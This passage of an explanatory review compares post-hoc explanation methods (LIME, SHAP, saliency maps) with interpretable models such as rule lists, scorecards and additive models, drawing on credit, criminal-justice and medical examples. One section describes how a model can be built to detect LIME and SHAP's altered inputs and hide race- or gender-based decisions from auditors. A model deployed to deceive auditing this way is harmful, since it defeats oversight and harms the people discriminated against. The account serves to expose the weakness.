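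*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified this result, arguing that the outcome depends on the task. In a picture of a single object, a good map of almost any network will highlight that object. When the researchers put two objects in each image and trained networks to label only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. The original tests therefore show that a map can look right when the model is worthless, but failing them doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task. Researchers still use the tests to check new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its new image model change when the model's parameters are randomised.

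### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on often look nothing like real cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this difference to build models that discriminate without appearing to. They trained a detector to tell real cases from altered copies, then used it to switch between two models. One decided real cases purely by race or gender, and the other used a harmless feature for anything that looked like an altered copy. The explanations from LIME and SHAP were therefore based mostly on the harmless model's behaviour.

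The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants. The attack made LIME rank the harmless feature first for 91% of the held-out applicants, although the model decided real cases by gender alone. On the COMPAS data and a set of crime statistics, the attack on LIME worked every time. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed gender from first place for 85% of the German applicants, but the combined model then made the same decision as the openly discriminatory one in only 80% of cases.

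A regulator who compared outcomes for men and women would have caught this model immediately. Subtler discrimination would be harder to find with either approach, but the experiment shows that an explanation is weak evidence when the model's supplier has a motive to cheat. Researchers are still studying defences, including in *SHLIME* (2025). *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, still lists the weakness as a limitation of both explanation methods.

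### Explanations that disagree

A lender can mislead people with much less effort by running several explanation methods and publishing the most flattering result. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the denial.

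The interviewees cared most about which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed, across types of model and data. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

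Two explanations of the same decision can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model adds 5 points of risk for each extra $1,000 of debt and 2 points for each missed payment. An applicant has average debt but five more missed payments than average. A method that reports slopes ranks debt first, with 5 points against 2. SHAP measures the difference from the average applicant, so it gives debt 0 points and missed payments 10. A bank that wants to say why this applicant is riskier than most should use SHAP.

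*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is a poor substitute for checking them against the model.

### Shortcuts that explanations miss

LIME exposed the flaw in the classifier of religious posts because anyone could see that "Posting" was a bad reason for its prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in images and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed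 to the output; methods that measure how much a model uses a human concept; and methods that rank the training examples that most influenced the model.

None of these was effective when the user didn't already know about the artefact, especially when it was something like a blurred background, which no highlighted region would reveal. Feature attributions also falsely suggested that sound models depended on an artefact. Of the four studies, this one most weakens the case for using explanations as a safety check, because a developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can often test for it directly.

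The result may not apply to every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether an explanation method can detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some can. However, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and others (2024) that widely used attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Bilodeau and others also found that methods designed for a specific question can do much better.

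### Stability in credit scoring

Recent research on lending has mostly confirmed that explanations are unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the robustness of explanations for a neural network on several datasets, including one on home-equity credit. LIME and SHAP both scored below 0.50, which the paper treats as highly unstable, while DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, scored higher. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) cites earlier work on credit scoring which found that LIME and SHAP become less stable as defaults become rarer in the data. This is a problem for lenders because most borrowers repay.

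Studies disagree about whether LIME or SHAP is less stable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME less stable across its datasets, including German Credit. On German Credit, LIME's stability also varied by model, from 0.79 for a random forest to 0.64 for LightGBM, both of which combine many decision trees. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable, in a test on synthetic data. But *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) ranked LIME the most stable of six methods on German Credit, where LIME and SHAP shared only six of their top ten features.

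"Stability" can mean several things, which is part of the difficulty. LIME may give two different explanations for the same applicant because it draws its altered copies at random. A bank can reduce this variation by drawing more copies. Reusing the same random numbers each time would only hide the problem. An explanation may also change when the applicant's details change slightly, and sometimes it should. If a model's predicted risk jumps when debts reach 40% of income, applicants at 39% and 41% need different explanations.

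Explanations can also change when a bank replaces its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept similar ranks, but the ranks of those in between varied widely. The paper advises lenders to examine these middle predictors closely before citing them to customers or regulators. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between the models, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. An applicant might therefore receive a different reason after a routine update, and each reason could be true of the model that produced it.

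Programs can now calculate exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, which *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes as the best performers on typical credit data. This removes sampling error but still requires a choice of how to fill in missing inputs. Another variant of SHAP reports a range for each feature's contribution, so a lender can see when two features are too close to rank.

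A stable explanation can still be wrong. In the 2018 tests, the maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even after the researchers had destroyed what the model had learned.

### Whether an approximation can give understanding

In July 2021 Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* that regulators shouldn't require explanations of medical AI. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* calls post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and says they give doctors "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the black box works. Babic and colleagues add that such explanations can confuse an investigation into a mistake, since investigators would be studying an approximation of the model that made the mistake. Requiring explanations could also push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, even where those are less accurate.

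Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar case that year in an article on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care. Oh reports that they worried about confirmation bias. A doctor who sees a map that highlights a patient's lung may assume the model found the sign of disease the doctor would have looked for, but the map shows only the location.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors trust colleagues whose explanations don't match how they reached their judgements. Users can gain functional understanding, which includes the ability to predict how the output would change if the inputs did. The paper cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations improved this ability, and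 a study in which radiologists made more accurate decisions with saliency maps.

Functional understanding is a better goal than a vague sense of insight, because researchers can test it. It also requires more fidelity than the defence suggests, because an approximation has to predict correctly how the model responds to changed inputs as well as what it does in existing cases. A surrogate for COMPAS that used race might predict past defendants' scores very well. But if COMPAS ignores race, anyone who relied on the surrogate would wrongly expect the score to change when only the defendant's race changed.

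Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote about a manager who rejects an upgrade, citing a lack of money but actually fearing for their own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but it is a poor guide to action, because finding the money wouldn't change the decision. Likewise, an applicant who is given a plausible but false reason for a refusal could fix the stated problem and still be refused.

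Oh defends the use of approximate explanations in scientific research, provided that scientists state the explanations' limits and test what they suggest. In one study, researchers trained a model to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue, and explanations of the model highlighted fat cells. The researchers then directly measured the distance between fat cells and clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was shorter in people with diabetes. That finding doesn't depend on whether the explanation was faithful to the model. Babic and colleagues also accept that approximations may help researchers generate hypotheses. An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when a doctor must decide on a biopsy today, because there is usually no time for a follow-up study.

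Other critics think the defence misunderstands what the methods produce. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff, 2025) argues that a black box has no recognisable beliefs or concerns, so nothing could count as its reasons. Graff would treat the output of these methods as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on a model too much. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) goes too far in objecting that an applicant who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that has "no formal relationship" to the model. Shapley values have to add up to the model's prediction, and a checked counterfactual shows what the model actually does.

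Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can't reliably reveal shortcuts and can encourage over-reliance. They reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. They recommend combining several explanations, asking doctors to make their own judgement before seeing the model's, and monitoring models after release. Combining methods offers some protection against cheating, since Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. It helps less against mistakes that the methods share, such as errors from running a model on impossible applicants.

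The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Babic and colleagues object mainly to making explanations compulsory, which Hatherley and colleagues don't propose. They also suggest letting doctors rerun a model with different inputs, such as a changed age or blood pressure, to see whether the patient's predicted risk moves. Each prediction would come from the model itself, so the doctor could gain some functional understanding of it without relying on an approximation.

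## How interpretable models are built

People can examine an interpretable model directly instead of relying on an approximation of it. Its developers first choose its form, such as a short list of rules. An algorithm then searches for the model of that form that best fits past cases. The result can look like a rule of thumb that an expert wrote from experience.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader checks in order, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It has three rules and a default:

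1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(misclassified training cases ÷ all training cases) + λ × number of rules

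The second term adds a penalty of λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a new rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Suppose a three-rule list misclassifies 340 of 1,000 people, for a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that corrected 8 of those errors would raise the total to 0.372, so the algorithm would leave it out. It would keep a rule that corrected 15, since the total would fall to 0.365.

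The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. This choice can disadvantage small groups. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm would reject a rule that corrected every error for a group of 5 people in 1,000.

Rudin estimates that checking every possible list could take a laptop until the end of the universe, so CORELS has to rule out most lists without examining them. For example, once it has found a list with a total of 0.37, it can ignore all lists of 37 or more rules, because their penalties alone would be at least 0.37. With mathematical shortcuts and fast code, it found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. If a short list proven to be the best possible still predicts poorly, the developer knows that the cause is the data or the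 limit on the list's form, and that a longer search won't help.

Anyone can find oddities in the Broward list by reading it. It predicts an arrest for a man with no prior offences if he is 20, but not if he is 21. For a woman with two prior offences, it predicts an arrest at 21 but not at 20. A neural network might contain similar jumps without a judge or defendant noticing.

### Scoring systems

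A scoring system adds up points and converts the total into a risk. People have written such systems by hand since at least 1928, when a criminologist's parole model gave people points for being a "recent immigrant". In Rudin's modern example, an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the factors and the points. The resulting system predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release.

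| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| A higher number of prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Consider an invented person who is 22 at release and has two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance. They get one point for the arrests and one for their age. The second row of the table comes from the formula

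risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − score))

A score of 2 gives a predicted risk of 73.1%, since exp(−1) is 0.368 and 1 ÷ 1.368 is 0.731. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. The same person released at age 30 would score 1 and have a predicted risk of 50%.

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes how RiskSLIM chooses the points. It minimises a measure of how badly the predicted risks fit the outcomes, plus a penalty, λ, for each factor on the card, and it allows only small whole numbers as points. If points can range from −10 to 10 and there are 20 candidate factors, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible cards. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights instead can discard useful information. Three factors with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although having all three would more than triple a person's odds of arrest. Rounding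 can also damage calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. On a well-calibrated card, about 73% of the people with a predicted risk of 73% are later arrested.

Training a card on slightly different records could produce different points, which would make any one version hard to defend. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reports that five training runs of RiskSLIM on overlapping parts of the Kentucky data all produced the same card for predicting drug offences within two years. The five runs also agreed on the card for violent offences over the same period.

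Developers can also require a card's scores to change in the direction people expect. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a related algorithm and makes predicted risk rise with adverse facts about a prisoner and fall as the prisoner responds to rehabilitation, which matches what prison staff expect. However, such a requirement can hide problems in the data. If the pneumonia researchers had required asthma to raise the predicted risk, their model would have looked sensible, and they might never have noticed that intensive care had distorted their records.

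### A score for seizures

Hospitals have a scoring system of this kind, 2HELPS2B, for estimating a patient's risk of a seizure in the near future. Most seizures in intensive care involve no convulsions, according to the review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, so doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) reproduces the 2HELPS2B scorecard, which was built with RiskSLIM. The card gives two points for brief rhythmic discharges and one point each for four other EEG findings and a previous seizure.

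| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The formula is the same as for the arrest card, except that 3 replaces the 1. Because the risks come from a formula, a hospital should compare them with its own records, for instance by checking whether about half of its patients who score 3 have seizures. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* cites several studies that validated the score in emergency and intensive-care patients who were critically ill or had acute brain injuries.

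That evidence is about predicting seizures, while *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score is also linked to patients failing to wake or dying in hospital. Doctors can also use the score to decide how long to monitor a patient. However, in a Swiss trial of 364 patients, continuous monitoring detected more abnormal activity than two 20-minute recordings but made no clear difference to deaths at six months.

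The card is also simple partly because a neurologist does the hardest part, recognising the rhythmic discharges in the recording, before anyone adds up the points. A colleague who doubts the score can check each pattern in the recording.

### Additive models

The arrest card treats everyone aged 18 to 24 alike and then drops a point at 25. An additive model can replace such steps with a separate curve for each input:

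g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, each *f* is a curve, and *g* puts the outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a bank's model starts at −2.0. An applicant's debts add 0.9, missed payments add 0.7 and income subtracts 0.4, for a total of −0.8. The predicted risk of default is then 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.8)), or 31%. A loan officer can find each contribution by locating the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of a chart and reading the height of the curve there.

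*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that Microsoft Research developed. The training procedure cycles through the inputs many times. At each step, it uses a single input to fit a small decision tree to the remaining errors. The trees for each input add up to a curve. The procedure repeats this on different samples of the data and averages the curves. The finished model stores these averaged curves as lookup tables, so it makes a prediction by looking up a few numbers and adding them.

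A developer can also edit these tables. Suppose the curve for debts dips at 60% of income because a few heavily indebted borrowers happened to repay. The developer can flatten the dip, which changes the predictions only for applicants in that range. Deleting an input and retraining is less precise, because the new model may recover much of the same pattern from related inputs. But an edit replaces evidence with someone's judgement. The edited model also needs testing again, because the algorithm fitted the other curves alongside the old one.

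Developers can also influence the curves during training. Liyanage and Thayasivam built a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They chose its settings using a penalty for predicting high incomes more often for one sex than the other. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth. A reader can see this change, but it doesn't prove that the model treats men and women more equally, because an input such as occupation can carry some of the same information.

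### What pairs of inputs cost

Sometimes the effect of one input depends on another. A powerful car might raise a 19-year-old driver's risk more than a 50-year-old's. An additive model can include a term for the pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which readers see as a heatmap instead of a curve. With 10 inputs there are 45 possible pairs, and with 40 there are 780, so someone has to choose which to include.

Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, used data on 163,212 Belgian motor policies to build such a model, which predicts the number of claims. They trained a small neural network for most of the curves. Nobody can make sense of the weights, but each network takes only one or two inputs, so a chart can show everything it does. They required predicted claims to rise as a driver's bonus-malus rating, which reflects past claims, got worse, and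 they penalised curves that bent sharply. The final model had seven curves and five heatmaps.

The heatmaps make the curves less informative by themselves. Once Laub and colleagues added pairs, the curves for driver's age, car's age, latitude and longitude all became less important. The car's age appears in three of the five heatmaps, so an actuary looking for its effect on one policy has to read a curve and three heatmaps and add the results. The same model can also look different, because part of an effect can be moved from a curve to a heatmap without changing any prediction. Laub and colleagues added a penalty that discourages this overlap.

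Modeling a pair of inputs together can also make a model easier to read. For example, the effect of latitude and longitude is easier to understand as a map than as two curves. Laub and colleagues did not go beyond pairs because effects of three or more inputs are hard to draw.

The curves describe the model exactly but may be less accurate about the world. When Laub and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with known curves, it recovered the general shapes but smoothed away some turning points. If the penalty on sharp bends removed a peak in claims at a certain age, an actuary looking at the smooth curve might wrongly conclude that there was no peak.

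### Comparing an image with past cases

For images, Rudin suggests imitating how experts explain their judgements to each other. A birdwatcher might say that a bird's head and throat look like those of a typical sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues built a neural network called "This looks like that" that works similarly. During training, it selects parts of the training images as prototypes for each class. To classify a new image, it compares parts of the image with these prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

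For example, a mole might have a similarity of 0.9 to a malignant prototype with a jagged border and 0.2 to one with a blue-grey patch. If the weights are 2 and 1, the evidence that the mole is malignant is 2.0. A similarity of 0.4 to a benign prototype with a brown patch, with a weight of 3, gives 1.2 as the evidence that it is benign, so the network predicts malignancy. Unlike a saliency map, these comparisons are part of the calculation that produced the prediction. If one of the malignant prototypes were a patch of surgical ink, a dermatologist could see that.

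Rudin and Carlson argue that doctors can decide whether to trust such a network if they know which past cases it uses and how it compares them. The cases are easier to see than the comparison, because the network learns for itself what counts as similar. A doctor who sees two matching borders may not know whether the network matched their shape, their colour or the lighting in the photographs. A prototype network is therefore harder to understand fully than a scorecard.

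### Layers and shorter formulas in lending

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. The model was additive, and Lumadjeng and colleagues describe the team's approach as combining readable scores for groups of features into an overall risk.

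This kind of layering can make a long model manageable. Suppose a bank sorts 24 facts about each applicant into six groups, such as debts and payment history, and scores each group. A loan officer can read the six scores, see that payment history is the problem, and then examine only the four facts behind that score. But the groups have to make sense to the reader. A group that combined missed payments with the applicant's postcode would only hide the detail.

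Another approach is to start with a long formula and shorten it. In 2026, Lumadjeng and colleagues started with one that predicts loan default by multiplying 42 features of the loan, each raised to a power. They simplified it in several ways and measured performance by PR-AUC, which is higher when a model ranks the loans that default above the others. Random guessing would score about 0.10 on these data.

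| Version of the loan model | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| All 42 features | 0.886 |
| About seven features, with exact powers | 0.885 |
| The same features, keeping only whether each raises or lowers the risk | 0.642 |
| Scorecard that splits each feature into high and low | 0.329 |
| Simple count of how many conditions hold | 0.300 |

Dropping 35 features barely affected the ranking, but turning exact amounts into "high" and "low" made it much worse. This loss is specific to these data and this method. On another set of credit records, the full formula scored 0.380 and the scorecard 0.303. Lumadjeng and colleagues also split most features at the median instead of searching for the best cutoffs, so the results don't show how well an optimised scorecard like RiskSLIM's would do.

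They also asked 36 people about the simplified versions. Those who worked in finance or risk tended to prefer the version that keeps only directions, choosing it in 57% of assessments. AI researchers chose the scorecard or count in 72%. The directional version may appeal because it reads like a plain sentence, but nobody could apply it from the wording alone, because the program still uses the exact amounts. The survey didn't test whether any of the versions helped people make better decisions.

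One seven-feature version also shows what a reader can learn from a short model. Six of its features, including total interest received and the time since the last payment, exist only after the bank has made the loan. The model might help a bank monitor existing borrowers, but the bank could not use it to decide on new applications. A reader would also notice that higher income raises the predicted risk of default. This would be strange as a general claim about borrowers, but the formula describes the effect of income when the other six features stay the same.

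### Hard cases

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions and makes a prediction at each end point, or leaf. If a tree has 500 leaves and its branches are balanced, anyone can follow a single applicant through it in about nine questions, which gives the applicant an exact account of the decision. But a regulator who wants to know how the tree treats older people would have to compare hundreds of paths. A program could compare them exactly, though the regulator would then be relying on the program instead of reading the model.

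The penalty on size would prevent a tree with 500 leaves. With λ at 0.01 per leaf, the leaves would add 5 to the total, while the error rate can add at most 1. A very large tree may also result from a poor search, so a developer should look for a smaller one before concluding that the problem needs 500 leaves.

A formula can also be short but uninformative. One of Lumadjeng and colleagues' datasets records card transactions as anonymised components, each a blend of several original measurements. On this data, their method reduced a fraud model from 30 features to three. An investigator could check the arithmetic but couldn't tell whether the model relied on something absurd, because nobody has said what the components measure. A bank could create the same problem by adding another company's risk score, calculated by a secret method, to its own short scorecard.

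Even a short model with meaningful inputs can mislead people who use it to decide what to change. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) simulated a factory in which larger batches needed more workers and used more energy, but the number of workers did not itself affect energy use. Readable models still gave the number of workers a large role because it rose and fell with batch size. A manager who read these models might cut staff to save energy, which would not reduce energy use.

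The models predicted energy use well while the factory ran as before. Total error was about 0.2% of actual energy use for an additive model and about 0.7% for a short formula found by a search program. Zapata Gonzalez then used the models to predict energy use if every batch had 300 units, leaving the other inputs at their recorded values. The errors rose to about 10% and 42%. When the same two kinds of model followed the true causal diagram and passed the effects of the change through it, the errors were only about 0.4% and 0.3%.

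That comparison favours the causal models, because Zapata Gonzalez gave them a diagram known to be correct. A bank would have to build its own diagram of why people default from expert knowledge and data, and it could not confirm every link. On four other simulated datasets, even the correct diagram helped much less. It reduced the additive model's typical error on such what-if questions only from about 112% to 105%, so the model was not much use with or without it.

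## Whether readable models cost accuracy, and who must prove it

Restricting a model's form rules out some formulas, and one of them might have predicted better. DARPA's explainable-AI programme assumed such a trade-off, but Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. People who say that readable models cost accuracy may be making any of three claims:

- On a fixed dataset, the best black box predicts new cases better than the best readable model.
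- The black box still predicts better after developers have corrected the data and chosen better inputs.
- People who use the black box make better final decisions than people who use the readable model.

The first claim rests on simple mathematics. Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate on new cases than the best model of any kind. But developers have to choose a model by its fit to a limited set of past cases. A flexible model may fit chance patterns in those cases, so a readable model is sometimes more accurate on new ones. The third claim depends on how people respond to a model. This is the claim Hatherley and colleagues dispute when they warn that doctors may ignore or misuse an opaque model.

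Rudin's best-known example concerns the second claim. In 2007, Rudin began working on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included dispatchers' free-text trouble tickets, cable records from the nineteenth century and a new set of inspection records. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) adds that complex methods such as boosting did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions about it. Rudin says this improved the predictions significantly, but gives no figure.

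The team could then have trained a black box on the corrected data. In New York the most accurate models were still short, readable ones, but on another project the black box might again have been more accurate. The example is good evidence that developers should build a readable model while preparing data, but weaker evidence that they should use it for the final predictions.

### The Rashomon set

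Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different formulas often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as

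R(F, θ) = { *f* in F : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + θ }

F is a set of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(*f*) is a model's error rate on the training data, *f*\* is the model in F with the lowest error rate, and θ is how far above that rate a model's error can be for the model to count as part of the Rashomon set. If the best tree is wrong in 10% of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in the Rashomon set divided by the number in F.

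The argument for readable models runs as follows:

1. On many datasets, the Rashomon set is large.
2. A large set is likely to contain whole neighbourhoods, each consisting of a model and everything similar to it.
3. Simple functions can approximate complex ones, so a big enough neighbourhood includes a simple model.
4. The set therefore probably contains a simple model that is almost as accurate as the best.

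*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set guarantees such a model. Semenova and colleagues explain why the set should be large when data are noisy, meaning that people with the same inputs can have different outcomes. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the labels. The model will appear wrong in 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The variance of its errors, *p*(1 − *p*), rises from 0.09 to 0.19, which makes its performance on past cases a poorer guide to its performance on new ones. Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between past and new performance, and the term in that limit that depends on variance would grow by 46%.

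An analyst who sees this gap will switch to a simpler kind of model, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the simpler models will perform almost as well as the best one, because the number of bad trees grows much faster with depth than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved under certain assumptions that this share is larger for shallower decision trees, and they observed the same pattern on 19 datasets.

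The argument is weaker when the inputs almost settle the outcome. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex network can keep reducing its errors until no simple model comes close. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be smaller for such problems. Even there, a trade-off isn't certain. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The paper adds that post-hoc explanations can lose accuracy for a similar reason. A black box always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a simple copy of it has to fit data without noise. The copy will generally lose accuracy, even where a simple model of the real outcomes would not.

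Noise also depends on which inputs the developer has. Two applicants with the same income and debts may differ in whether they repay, and a lender who could see their bank transactions might predict which one will. Richer data could therefore create an accuracy gap between readable models and more complex ones.

A more basic limit is that "almost" allows some loss of accuracy. With θ at 0.01, the set includes models that make one extra error in every 100 cases, and whether that loss is acceptable is part of the dispute. The theorem is also about simplicity, which doesn't guarantee readability, and it doesn't provide a way to find the simple model.

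### Crime, credit and heart attacks

The most famous comparison is between COMPAS, which has 130 or more inputs, and the three-rule list from Broward County. Rudin reports that their true and false positive rates are similar but gives no figures. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the result shows that a complicated commercial product added little, but not that short rules match the best machine-learned black box. To support that second claim, Rudin cites studies in which standard and readable methods predicted rearrest about equally well across many types of crime. Laub and colleagues cite a 2023 paper with the same finding.

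Rudin says readable models and black boxes performed equally well on the credit data from FICO's 2018 competition. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce AUC scores for three other datasets. The explainable boosting machine is Microsoft's readable additive model, while random forests and XGBoost combine too many trees for anyone to read.

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable boosting machine |
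|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

These scores come from the documentation of the software that provides the explainable boosting machine, so its developers had an interest in the result. In September 2026, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues published a larger and more independent comparison, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a survey of 442,067 Americans to compare how well ten models predicted who had ever had a heart attack. One was TabICL, a foundation model for tables. Developers train such a model in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It then takes the labelled cases of a new dataset as context and predicts the rest without further training.

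All ten models had an AUC of about 0.89 at first. Two of the inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often come after a heart attack, so they would be little use for warning of one. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The explainable boosting machine then scored 0.843, TabICL 0.844 and logistic regression 0.841. The choice of inputs therefore affected AUC about ten times as much as the choice of model.

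The readable model was also unfair at first. With one threshold for everyone, it detected 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues edited its curves and adjusted its starting values for each sex, which reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to one. But separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and they also worked for XGBoost, so closing the gap did not require a readable model.

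### Current benchmarks for tables

Broader benchmarks are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and ranked methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win on about 10 datasets for each one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings of 99 entries as of autumn 2026. The ratings for the last three models in this table are for tuned versions that combine several settings.

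| Model | All 51 datasets | Classification (38) | Regression (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| CatBoost, which combines many trees | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Based on these ratings, the explainable boosting machine should lose to CatBoost on about 70% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. The gap between CatBoost and the readable model is much smaller in classification, which covers yes-or-no questions such as whether a borrower will default.

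Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so TabICL's lead of 0.001 in the heart attack study would count as a full win. Cheng and colleagues also report improvability, roughly the share of a method's error that the best method on each dataset would remove. It averages 21% for the explainable boosting machine, 17% for CatBoost and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. The explainable boosting machine's typical shortfall is therefore larger than the gap in the heart attack study, but CatBoost shares most of that shortfall.

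Additive models are sometimes less accurate partly because they usually stop at pairs of inputs. Suppose borrowers default exactly when an odd number of three facts are true of them, and all eight combinations are equally common. Knowing only two of the facts doesn't help predict default, so a model built from single inputs and pairs would be right half the time. A decision tree with eight leaves would always be right, and people could read it. A developer who tries only one readable form may therefore blame readability for a loss of accuracy that another readable form would avoid.

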